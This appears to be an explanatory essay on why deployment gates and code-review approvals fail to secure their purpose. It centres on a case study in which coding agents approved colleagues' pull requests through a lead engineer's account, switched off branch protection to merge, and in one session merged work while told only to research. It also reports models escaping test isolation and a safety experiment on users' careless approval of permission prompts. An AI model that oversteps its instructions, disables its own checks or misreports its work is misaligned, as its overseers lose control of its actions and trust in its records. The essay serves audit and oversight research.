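# Why mechanical access controls fail to encode the intent behind AI deployment gates

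## What a deployment gate is and how its condition differs from its purpose

A deployment gate is a point in a process that opens only when a stated condition holds. Software companies place gates between new code and the servers that customers use, so that each change needs, for example, a colleague's approval or a passing test. AI companies use gates to control the changes written or shipped by coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run commands and use developer tools on their own over many steps. They also use gates to control the release of AI models, as a new model moves from research to use by the company's own staff and then to the public.

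The gating purpose, or gating intent, is what the people who set up a gate want it to ensure, such as that a competent person has examined a change or that a model will not help anyone build a weapon. The gate condition is what the gate actually tests, and it is always a fact in some record, such as an approval under a certain account. Meeting the condition usually fulfills the purpose, but not always, so a gate can work exactly as configured and still let through a change that the people who set it up would have stopped.

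### The path of a code change

A software team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that holds every version of every file. One sequence of versions, the main branch, contains the code the team ships. To change that code, an engineer creates a separate branch, edits the code there and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the main branch and shows every line that differs. These steps require a credential, such as a password or a digital key. Each credential has a permission scope, which defines what its holder can do and which resources they can use. Read permission lets the holder view the code, write permission lets them push edits to ordinary branches, and admin permission also lets them change the settings, including the gates.

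Branch protection is the group of settings that enforces approvals and checks on the main branch or any other named branch. *About protected branches*, from the documentation of the code-hosting service GitHub, describes the usual settings. One is a required approval, which means that a change needs a recorded approval from an account other than its author's. Repository owners choose how many approvals are needed and whether anyone with write permission can give them or the designated owner of that part of the code must be included. The rule is based on separation of duties, the principle that no single person may complete a sensitive action alone. Owners can also require continuous integration (CI) checks, which are automated test runs that must pass before a merge. Once every requirement is met, someone with write permission merges the pull request, or GitHub does so automatically.

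The last step is deployment, in which an automated job copies the merged code to production, the servers that customers use. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes further gates for this step. Owners can name up to six people or teams as reviewers, one of whom must approve before the job proceeds, and can impose a delay of up to 30 days. Reviewers need only read permission, so someone who cannot edit the code can still approve its release. The job needs stronger credentials, such as the key to the production servers, and GitHub withholds them until a reviewer approves. An engineer can therefore get a change into production without holding the production key.

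A coding agent can take any of these steps if somebody has given it the required credential. The rules apply to accounts and permissions, and they work much the same whether a person or an agent is using the account.

GitHub applies gate conditions literally. A required check opens the gate if its status is "successful, skipped, or neutral", so a test that never ran can count as well as one that passed. Any person or integration with write permission can set that status, unless the repository's owners specify that only one app's reports count. If the author adds new lines after a reviewer approves a change, the approval lapses only if the owners have turned on a setting for this. These rules are lenient for good reasons. A team may want to skip the payment tests when somebody corrects a help page, and few reviewers would want to approve a pull request again after every typo fix. But a green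 tick is not enough to conclude that the program works.

### The path of an AI model

A model's route from research to release is less standardized, and each developer defines its own. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its version, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November 2026. It has three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. To move from one stage to the next, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

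During research, OpenAI staff train and test the model in an environment without internet access. Internal deployment ends that isolation so that employees can use the model for real work. The model at once gains access to the internet, the staff's Slack messages, and OpenAI's source code and internal infrastructure. Before internal deployment, as 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI tests alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and how easily people can monitor the model. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. Others replay records of earlier coding work to measure how the model tends to behave. For public release, OpenAI runs further evaluations and publishes a summary of the results, and it adds tests by outside parties for the most capable models.

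Whether these gates open depends partly on how a model compares with a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model at the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

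Applying the thresholds takes judgment, however. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its pre-deployment evaluations as measures of "proxies" for risk, and bases the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold on their results and a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI also records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* asks for more, with the aspiration of a full safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

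This process involves more judgment than a CI check, but the model still goes forward once a decision is on record. A recorded approval looks the same whether the evaluations behind it were thorough or had a blind spot. The evaluations for the GPT-4o update had one, and the update produced what Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* called "a suddenly sycophantic ChatGPT".

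### A test on a record and a claim about the world

Software engineers described this gap long before coding agents existed. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separated what a customer wants from what a machine can do about it. A requirement is a condition on the environment, the part of the world where the machine will have its effects. A specification is a condition only on the events and states that the machine shares with that environment, through its sensors, switches and keyboards. Jackson wrote the relation between them as

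E, S ⊢ R

where R is the requirement, S the specification, E a set of assertions about how the environment behaves, and the symbol ⊢ means that R follows from what stands to its left. If the machine satisfies S, and the environment really has the properties in E, then R comes true.

A required approval fits this scheme well. R, the purpose of the gate, is that a second engineer has examined the change and found it sound. S requires the server to refuse a merge until the record contains an approval from an account other than the author's. E contains the assumptions that connect S to R, such as that engineers approve only what they have examined and that each account has one human user. Nobody programs E into the server. When E is false, the server can satisfy S while R fails.

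The server cannot enforce R itself because it can act only on events it can detect. For Jackson, a specification must come down to instructions such as "whenever c is true do not permit e to occur", where the machine can work out c entirely from the history of events it shares with the world. He gave the example of a lift whose owner wants it to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. This wish is easy to state precisely, but no program can fulfil it with ordinary lift equipment, because the buttons and floor sensors do not identify passengers. Similarly, a repository server can register a click on "approve", which is as unambiguous as a keystroke (another of Jackson's examples), but it cannot detect whether the reviewer understood the change.

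An electronic handbrake in van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* illustrates the danger. The handbrake is required to release when the engine speeds up, and the specification sets one variable to "off" when another is "up". This assumes that an engine speeds up because the driver wants to leave, but van Lamsweerde notes that it also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. A controller with this specification would release the brake of a parked car whose driver only wanted to cool down, and checking the software against the specification would find no fault.

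The gate condition is a yes-or-no test on a record, and two people with access to the record will get the same answer. The gating purpose is a claim about the world. Somebody has to gather evidence to settle it, and people may disagree about the result.

### Four combinations

Suppose an online shop requires one approval for any change to the code that adds sales tax at checkout. The gate condition is a recorded approval from an account other than the author's. The gating purpose is to have a second engineer check the new tax rates. When a change with new rates goes live, the condition and the purpose can each be met or unmet, which gives four possible cases.

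| | Purpose achieved | Purpose defeated |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition met** | A colleague works through the rates, finds them right and approves. The gate has done its job. | A colleague approves without opening the change, and customers pay double tax. The gate is satisfied but defeated. |
| **Condition unmet** | A colleague checks the rates at the author's desk but records nothing, and an administrator overrides the gate. This is a bypass, though a harmless one. | Nobody checks the rates, an administrator overrides the gate, and customers pay double tax. This is a harmful bypass. |

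A gate is satisfied but defeated when its condition is fully met but its purpose is not achieved. In a bypass, a change goes forward without meeting the condition because someone or something broke, disabled or avoided the gate. A search for live changes without an approval will find both of the bypasses in the table, but it cannot distinguish the careful approval from the careless one, because both leave the same record.

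Unless someone overrides the gate, a change without approval waits, so good changes are sometimes delayed. Avoiding these delays is one reason to let administrators bypass the gate, and GitHub's branch and deployment rules both allow this by default.

The purposes in the right-hand column need care because a gate can have both an immediate purpose and a further one. If the colleague reads the rates attentively but misses a wrong digit, a second person has checked the rates, but the shop's customers still pay the wrong tax. Whether the gate was defeated depends on whether the owners wanted an attentive second reading or correct rates. They may never have written that down, so anyone who calls a gate defeated should name the purpose and give some reason for attributing it to the owners.

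### Bypass, and why the difference matters

A February 2025 change to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example of bypass. Like other chatbots, Grok works from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before each user's question, so one edit can change its answers everywhere at once. That month, users noticed an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI reverted the change.

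Three months later it happened again, with worse results. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt for the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the streaming service Max, according to Newsday (2025). This time xAI referred to a gate, saying in a statement that VentureBeat printed that the incident had "circumvented" its existing code review process for prompt changes. The change went live without the required review, and for some hours xAI lost control of what Grok told the public.

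The May case was a bypass according to xAI, whose account is the only one available and doesn't name anyone or explain how the change got through. The February case is harder to classify. Babuschkin's remark shows that the employee consulted no one, but not whether any rule required a review at the time, and without such a rule there was no gate to bypass.

AI systems can break through barriers too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, models in an internal test bypassed the controls isolating them and compromised systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

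Auditors draw a similar line when they examine the controls on a company's accounts. *AS 2201*, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), defines a deficiency in design as a necessary control that is missing, or one that would miss its objective even if it operated as designed. A deficiency in operation occurs when a well-designed control does not work as designed in practice, or when the person who carries it out lacks the authority or competence to do so effectively. The May change to Grok looks like a failure of operation, and the February change looks like a failure of design if xAI had no review rule. Deployment gates don't fit these categories exactly, because auditors count the reviewer as part of the control. They would call an approval by an incompetent reviewer a failure of operation, but that approval still meets the gate's condition if the software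 checks only that an approval exists. The PCAOB also forbids auditors to infer that a control is effective from the absence of errors. By the same reasoning, a year of correct tax bills would not prove that anyone at the shop reads the changes.

The right repair depends on whether someone bypassed the gate or met its condition without serving its purpose. A bypass calls for stronger enforcement, such as the additional checks xAI promised in May so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. GitHub's option to apply the same rules to administrators as to everyone else also strengthens enforcement. But stronger enforcement doesn't help if people already meet the condition without serving the purpose. If the shop's engineers approve tax changes without reading them, extending the rule to administrators will only produce more unread approvals.

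Before October 2023, a required reviewer on GitHub who started a deployment could also approve it, according to GitHub's *Actions* (2023). This met the condition, approval by a listed reviewer, even if no second person had looked at the deployment. Stricter enforcement would not have helped, so GitHub added an option that changes the condition to prevent whoever starts a deployment from approving it. GitHub's documentation now says that with this setting more than one person always reviews a deployment. But the check establishes only that the approval came from a different account, even if an AI agent was giving approvals through a person's account, as in the Bashi AI audit.

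## Approvals that an AI agent gave through a person's account

A rule that compares two accounts ensures that two people are involved only if each account belongs to one person and nobody else acts through it. Software-enforced separation of duties has always depended on this assumption.

The principle comes from accounting. A clerk who enters suppliers' invoices should not also sign the cheques, because they could invent a supplier and pay it. If two people share the work, they would have to conspire to commit fraud, and either may notice the other's mistakes. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied the principle to computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that research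 on data security had favored confidentiality, which the defense establishment needed, at the expense of integrity. Integrity means, roughly, that the data are right and that nobody has altered them improperly.

Clark and Wilson started from the limit that Jackson would describe ten years later: a computer cannot look into the warehouse to see whether the goods have arrived. A company can make up for this by dividing the work, so that one person authorizes an order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice and another authorizes payment. If the records then agree, the goods are probably on the shelf, because false records would take several people's cooperation. To enforce the division, the computer keeps a list of permitted combinations, each of the form

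(user, program, data)

and lets a user run a program on some data only if that combination is on the list. Somebody has to certify that the list keeps incompatible steps in different hands. Whoever can edit the list for a program may not run that program, since otherwise one person could take over every step of a transaction.

The "user" in each combination is only a login name. People have always occasionally broken the assumption of one person per account by sharing passwords, but a coding agent working through its owner's account breaks it with every action.

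### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, measured what happens to a required approval under these conditions. Adam Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for credit funds. Manji and two software engineers make up the engineering team. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit because prospective clients wanted to know how it protects their documents. In a SOC 2 audit, an outside auditor examines a service company's controls and reports on them for its customers.

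The change-management criterion of that audit, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorize, document, test, approve and implement changes to meet its objectives, but does not itself require a second person. It appears in the *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), with more detailed "points of focus", such as having a process to approve changes before implementing them. The audit firm Wolf & Company, in *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, interprets the points that the AICPA revised in 2022 to mean that no one should approve or test their own work. But EY, in *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), notes that a company need not meet every point of focus. Bashi AI chose the non-author approval as its evidence for the criterion, and wanted auditors to be able to find answers to their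 questions in the repository's own records.

Manji collected all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July 2026, when the repository began, and 16 October. He compared GitHub's records of them with the saved transcripts of agent sessions. A session is one continuous run of a coding agent, and every session used Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so the surviving ones start on 14 September. Manji searched them for commands that approved or merged a pull request and matched each command to the GitHub event that followed. He checked 30 random matches by hand and found one error.

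By Manji's count, agents had a part in at least 657 of the 786 pull requests. An explicit marker, such as a co-author line, identifies 229 of them. He inferred that agents had a part in the other 428 because they came from his own account, which agent sessions nearly always operated. The transcripts confirmed this for 330 of the 342 he could check. Of the remaining 129 pull requests, 63 came from a bot that updates third-party code, and 66 had no marker and came from the engineers, who also used agents.

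No agent had its own GitHub identity. Manji ran many sessions in parallel, mostly through his own login. Some wrote code, and one, the orchestrator, planned the work and ran the merges. Another, the project-management session, reviewed the engineers' pull requests and approved them through Manji's account. He intended this workflow. The gate required every change entering the main branch or production to have one approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of a required check.

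The team adopted the gate in stages. During a setup period, up to 27 September, administrators could merge without an approval, and usually did. In a transition period, from 28 September to 2 October, the rule applied, but administrators switched it off for individual merges while they dealt with a security problem. From 3 October the rule stayed on. Manji calls everything after 27 September the gated phase. For each merge, he checked whether the approval and the passing check both came before the merge and applied to the exact version merged. The counts leave out the dependency bot.

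| Period and destination | Merges | Merges with both |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, all branches | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, all branches | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, main branch | 263 | 263 (100%) |
| Enforced, other branches | 10 | 4 (40%) |

All 263 changes had a valid approval. For 192 of them, it came from an engineer's account, usually on a pull request that one of Manji's sessions had opened. For the other 71, the only valid approval came from Manji's account. That account approved 86 pull requests from colleagues in the gated phase, and an agent session submitted all 86 approvals. Of the 71 changes, 57 carried marks of an engineer's agent, so one agent had helped write the change and another had submitted its approval, while GitHub displayed the names of two people. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes were in production.

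### Why the gate condition held on all 71

Manji's test, which he calls the core gate property, is a short algorithm. Take a pull request with author account *a*, final version *h* and merge time *t*. The algorithm computes two yes-or-no values:

- *approved*: at least one review approves version *h*, comes from an account other than *a*, and has a time before *t*;
- *checked*: among the runs of the required check on *h* that started before *t*, the latest one succeeded and finished before *t*.

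The property holds if *approved* and *checked* are both true. The algorithm ignores approvals that GitHub has dismissed or that the same reviewer has since replaced. It examines every attempt at the check, so a later rerun cannot hide an earlier failure. It uses only the records and does not depend on branch protection having been on, so it can find merges that the platform failed to stop. It found 24 of these in the gated phase.

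In one of the 71, an engineer's account opens the pull request, so *a* is the engineer. The project-management session reviews it and submits an approval, usually through a script that first confirms that every check on the latest version has passed. The approving account is Manji's, which differs from *a*. The approval names *h* and comes before *t*, so *approved* is true. The required check has passed on *h*, so *checked* is also true.

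If Manji had read every line and clicked the button himself at the same moment, the algorithm's inputs would have been the same, so no algorithm could tell the two cases apart from these records. The transcripts show that a session submitted the approval, but not who made the decision. Manji writes that he made some of the decisions himself and had a session pass them on, and left others to sessions that he had told to review adversarially, but he kept no record of which were which.

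If the gate's purpose was to have a second person decide on each change, it was satisfied but defeated whenever Manji left an approval entirely to a session, and nobody can now say how many of the 71 approvals were made that way. Bashi AI also wanted its repository to show an auditor who had approved each change. That purpose failed on all 71, because an auditor would take them for approvals by the technical lead.

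The other 192 merges can't serve as a human comparison group either, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer, whom he calls E1, told him that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then validates their findings and decides what to post. GitHub records all this as one approval. E1 at least described a human check at the end of the process, but Manji could not describe one for his own account.

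The gap between who acts and who decides also exists outside Bashi AI. Manji credits this observation to Chung and Hassan, who classified 29,585 pull requests involving agents by who initiated and who approved them. They used public repositories, where an agent often has its own visible identity.

### Merges that went around the gate

The study also contains plain bypasses, most of them during the five-day transition period. On 29 September a script turned off the approval requirement, merged one pull request and turned the requirement back on ten seconds later. From the next day, under a recorded emergency change, scripts suspended the rule for administrators before each merge and restored it right after. In all, 16 merges into main and one release into production violated the control in this period. Reviewers later approved 13 of the 17 but never approved the other four.

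Agent sessions issued every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts, though people may have made others through GitHub's website, which the transcripts don't record. On 25 September one session extended the rule to administrators, and about an hour later another lifted it. That second session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule that afternoon. Manji does not count those merges as violations because the team only began working under the rule on 28 September. Even so, the episode shows that a setting offers little protection against a session that can edit it. To prevent this, Clark and Wilson bar anyone who edits the list from running the programs on it. Manji's account broke their rule from the start because it could approve and merge pull requests and also change the protection settings.

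Four of the bypasses involved a second failure. On 1 October, with enforcement off, only the merge script still checked the CI result. It read a summary status for each pull request instead of the result of the required check on the latest version, so it merged four pull requests that had not passed. Three had a failed run on record, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. The change log listed all four as green. These merges bypassed branch protection, because the required check had not passed. But the script was also a gate, and its condition was satisfied while its purpose was defeated, because the summary status was good. The merges probably did little damage, since the failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day. The team later changed the script to read the result of the required check.

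In the fastest episode, the orchestrator session merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds, with neither a bypass nor a defeat. Agents had built a redesign of the product's interface as a stack of eight pull requests, each building on the branch of the one below. An engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15 on 14 October. The session then merged the upper seven one at a time, from the top down. Each merge changed the pull request beneath it, so for six of the seven, the engineer's approval was for an outdated version, and the required check on the new version had not started. Those checks started 8 to 11 minutes later, and all of them passed.

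No gate blocked the merges because Bashi AI deliberately protected only main and production. The design worked. When the combined change of 1,325 lines reached the bottom pull request, GitHub dismissed the old approval, and the change entered main only after the engineer had approved the new version and the check had passed on it. But the design did not protect the history, in which the technical lead appears to have merged seven pull requests in under a minute, six of them on outdated approvals.

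Written instructions to agents proved weaker than any of these gates. On 19 August a session told only to research and report merged two pull requests and replaced another with a new one. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the session's report. No mechanism checked the session's actions against its instructions, so there was no gate condition to meet or miss. Written corrections accumulated in files that later sessions read. Of the 45 that the team wrote between 21 September and 8 October, three were fully enforced by a mechanism, seven were partly enforced, and 35 were only text. Manji sorted them with a model's help and no second person checked the results, so the exact split is uncertain.

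Two approvals that E1 gave on 16 October, just after the study's cutoff, are the clearest cases of a gate whose conditions were met but whose purpose was defeated. E1 approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both without the fix. E1 later opened the fix for one of them as a separate pull request. E1 had considered the changes and clearly meant them to wait for the fix, but said so only in the text of the review, which the gate does not check. A formal request for changes would have blocked both merges.

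### The objection from delegated signatures

Bashi AI's 71 merges can be seen as ordinary delegation. Managers have long let other people sign for them, as when an assistant uses the signature stamp or a deputy clicks "approve" on the director's laptop, and the manager remains answerable for the result. On this view, it should not matter that the delegate was a program.

Manji accepts most of this. He writes that agents did not create a new kind of control failure, because companies had shared logins, unenforced rules and faulty merge scripts long before coding agents. In his view, what changed is how often people's systems triggered these weaknesses, and that the actor each time was a session using a person's account.

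The change in frequency makes an approval weaker evidence that the account's owner made the decision. If an assistant signs for a director a few times a year, an auditor who samples the director's signatures will mostly find the director's own decisions. But a sample of the approvals that Manji's account gave his colleagues in the gated phase would contain none that he submitted himself.

The 57 merges with agents on both sides may also differ in kind from the case of two managers' assistants, who are different people, so that one may well catch what the other misses. At Bashi AI, the writing agent and the approving agent were both Claude Code. The model may tend to overlook the same errors when reading code that it tends to make when writing it, although a fresh session told to find faults has some independence. Manji raises a related worry about E1's method, that a person who only validates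 an agent's findings may share its blind spots. The worry is plausible, but the study has no data on how many faults the approving sessions missed.

### How far one firm's records reach

The evidence, which no auditor has examined, comes from one company with one repository and three engineers, and enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper, with Claude helping to analyze the data and draft the text. He also manages the two engineers who answered his survey. The company's GitHub plan did not include the audit log, so the dates when enforcement was turned on and off come from the transcripts and from a change log that agents helped to write. That change log also listed failed checks as passing.

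Because of these limits, nobody can estimate from Bashi AI how common such approvals are elsewhere. But one well-documented case is enough to show that a repository can record a complete set of non-author approvals without recording who decided. Manji's counts of approvals and merges come from GitHub's own data, and he had little to gain from publishing them just before an audit.

Manji warns that the 71 approvals are easy to misread. No one can establish who decided them, and he may have decided many of them himself. It would be wrong to report either that 27% of the 263 merges into main had no human approval or that all of them had one.

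### Identities, named approvers and protected settings

Manji's main proposal is to give agents their own identities. GitHub would then show that an agent had opened, reviewed or merged a pull request, and the 71 merges would have looked different from the rest. He reports that another software project moved its agent to a separate identity in October 2026 after finding the same problem. Separate identities alone are not enough, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews. An agent with its own account could still give the one approval the gate requires.

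So the rule that counts approvals has to distinguish people from agents. One way is to require a code owner's approval and name only people as owners. Agents can then still comment, but their approvals do not open the gate. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) describes a newer option, a rule that requires a set number of approvals from a named team for changes to particular files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of two approvals from the security team for any change to the login code. Both methods rely on lists of accounts, so they keep agents out only if no agent can use a listed account. At Bashi AI, any such list would have included Manji's account.

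For that reason he wants the decision to come through a channel that the agent cannot use, such as an approval from an identity that no agent holds. A note of who decided is weak evidence if the agent can write it. Until such a channel is in place, he proposes to disclose agent-submitted approvals in the company's description of its system for the SOC 2 audit.

His remaining proposal that bears directly on the incidents is to let only people change the protection settings, which applies Clark and Wilson's rule about the list to agents. This would have stopped sessions from suspending the gate on their own. A person could still have allowed the emergency merges, but would have had to make each exception personally, which takes more deliberate effort than letting a script do it.

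When Manji finished writing, three days after the study's cutoff, agents still acted through his account and the stack branches were still unprotected. The company had adopted only one of the eight measures on his checklist, the corrected reading of the required check. It planned to apply four others, including separate identities, before the audit.

GitHub already makes some of these distinctions for its own agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when someone asks Copilot to write a change, that person's approval does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve. GitHub in effect treats the requester as an author. The rule depends on the work being identified as Copilot's, so it could not have applied at Bashi AI, where Claude Code acted through people's logins and the pull requests looked like theirs.

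For reviews, by contrast, GitHub now allows Copilot's approval to count toward required approvals. Copilot's reviews formerly did not count, as GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* states. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced the change in September 2026. The feature is off by default. Administrators can allow it for a whole enterprise, an organization or a single repository, and can limit it to certain files. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. Once the feature is on, Copilot's approval satisfies the rule "the same way a teammate's approval would", according to GitHub's documentation. A repository that requires one approval can then merge an engineer's change that no other person has seen.

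This is more honest than the arrangement at Bashi AI, because Copilot approves under its own name, and since November teams have been able to identify its output automatically, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). Owners who turn it on have decided that a program's review is good enough for those files. The danger is that other people, such as customers, auditors, or engineers who joined before the setting changed, may still take "one approval required" to mean that a colleague has looked.

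SLSA, a framework of security levels for the software supply chain, is stricter and avoids the ambiguity by defining its terms. Its fourth source level requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch. SLSA's *Source* specification defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. It treats automation separately, as a "trusted robot". An organization may grant a trusted robot standing exceptions, but no one may be able to influence the robot's identity or code unilaterally. A session that takes its orders from one technical lead would have difficulty meeting that condition. SLSA also requires controls to run continuously. Changes were merged while Bashi AI's rule was off, so the company could claim continuous enforcement from 3 October at the earliest.

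Yet a source control system has to implement even this definition by comparing accounts. If Bashi AI adopted every remedy, with separate identities for agents, approval rights for three named people and protection settings that no agent could reach, each merge into main would show that somebody holding a person's credential had approved that exact version. As long as agents could not reach the credential, the approval came from a person. This would improve on the present record, but Manji would have had to give about five more approvals a day in the enforced period.

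Identity rules would still not establish whether the person had judged the change. E1 described re-approving a pull request after an update that left its content unchanged as "close to zero effort". Such updates were common. In the gated phase, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because of later commits, 29 of them when someone only brought a branch up to date with main. A quick re-approval would satisfy every identity rule, as would the two approvals that E1 gave on a condition. In those two cases E1 had considered the change and reached a decision, but the gate opened contrary to that decision.

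## Approvals by people who did not examine the request

An approval is good evidence for a change only if the approver looked at the change, understood what it would do and decided on that basis to let it through. GitHub stores only an account, a version of the code, a time and the status "approved", which don't show whether the approver did any of these things.

An approval can lack just one of attention, understanding and the decision. E1's two conditional approvals at Bashi AI lacked only the decision to let the changes through as they stood. In other cases, people approve something without looking at it or without understanding what they saw.

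An approver's attention is easiest to study in permission prompts. A coding agent may ask the user to allow or refuse a command before running it. Each prompt is a small gate meant to stop damaging commands, and its condition is met when the user clicks "allow".

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

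Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The other 910 met the gate's condition and defeated its purpose.

Anthropic tested auto mode, a setting in which an automated classifier judges each action in place of the user, on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved, and allowed 6 that a tester had refused. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

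| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, people rarely caught what the classifier missed. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

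The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to each request as they have more to approve. However, each tester met only one swapped prompt, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue also doesn't explain most of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

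The test setting limits what anyone can infer about ordinary work. The testers did not own the code and would have lost nothing if it were deleted. Some may have reasonably assumed that no command could do much harm in a test environment. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, which would make the 13.6% figure too high.

Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in an announcement that auto mode would become the default for many customers a week later. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. It also omits how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. This omission weakens the comparison with the classifier, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, but it does not affect the count of people who clicked "allow".

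Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose to approve each command may have been doing riskier work. For high-stakes changes to production, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

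### What people approve in their own work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone is weak evidence that they approve without examining the requests, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, a higher rate than for commands, so they evidently do not click "yes" to everything. Users know better than anyone whether a plan describes what they wanted, but to judge a command, they may have to work out the effects of a line of shell code while thinking about something else. Part of the gap must also come from the requests themselves, since an agent probably proposes unwanted plans far more often than dangerous commands. The contrast is therefore good evidence that people exercise judgment over plans, but weaker evidence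 that they fail to do so over commands.

A survey of developers supports the same conclusion. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues questioned 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

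Wu and colleagues also asked respondents about seven kinds of agent action, such as running privileged commands or reading files that contain passwords, and how often they approved each without close review. Of the 203 respondents, 64% often did so for at least one kind. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

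Respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), and the association held after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported doing this more than others for six of the seven kinds of action. Wu and colleagues do not consider the habit a mistake in itself, because a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action. Their data are self-reports from volunteers and cannot establish causation, but they give little support to the idea that warning people about the risks will make them read the prompts.

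Many users go further and stop the prompts from appearing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Fatigue can lead to these bypasses as well as to careless approvals. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. A company that responds to careless approvals by adding prompts may therefore see more careless approvals and more bypasses.

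### Reviewers who looked and still missed the fault

A pull request usually gets more attention than a permission prompt, but the reviewer may still not understand the code. Half of the developers in the survey agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Reviewers had this problem before coding agents existed. Wu and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Bacchelli and Bird found that code reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes.

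Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, submitting each result once it had passed a set of automatic checks and they were satisfied with it. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the checks in two, and in the other two contained a silent defect, a fault that the checks did not expose. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

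Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a known outcome. They missed 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

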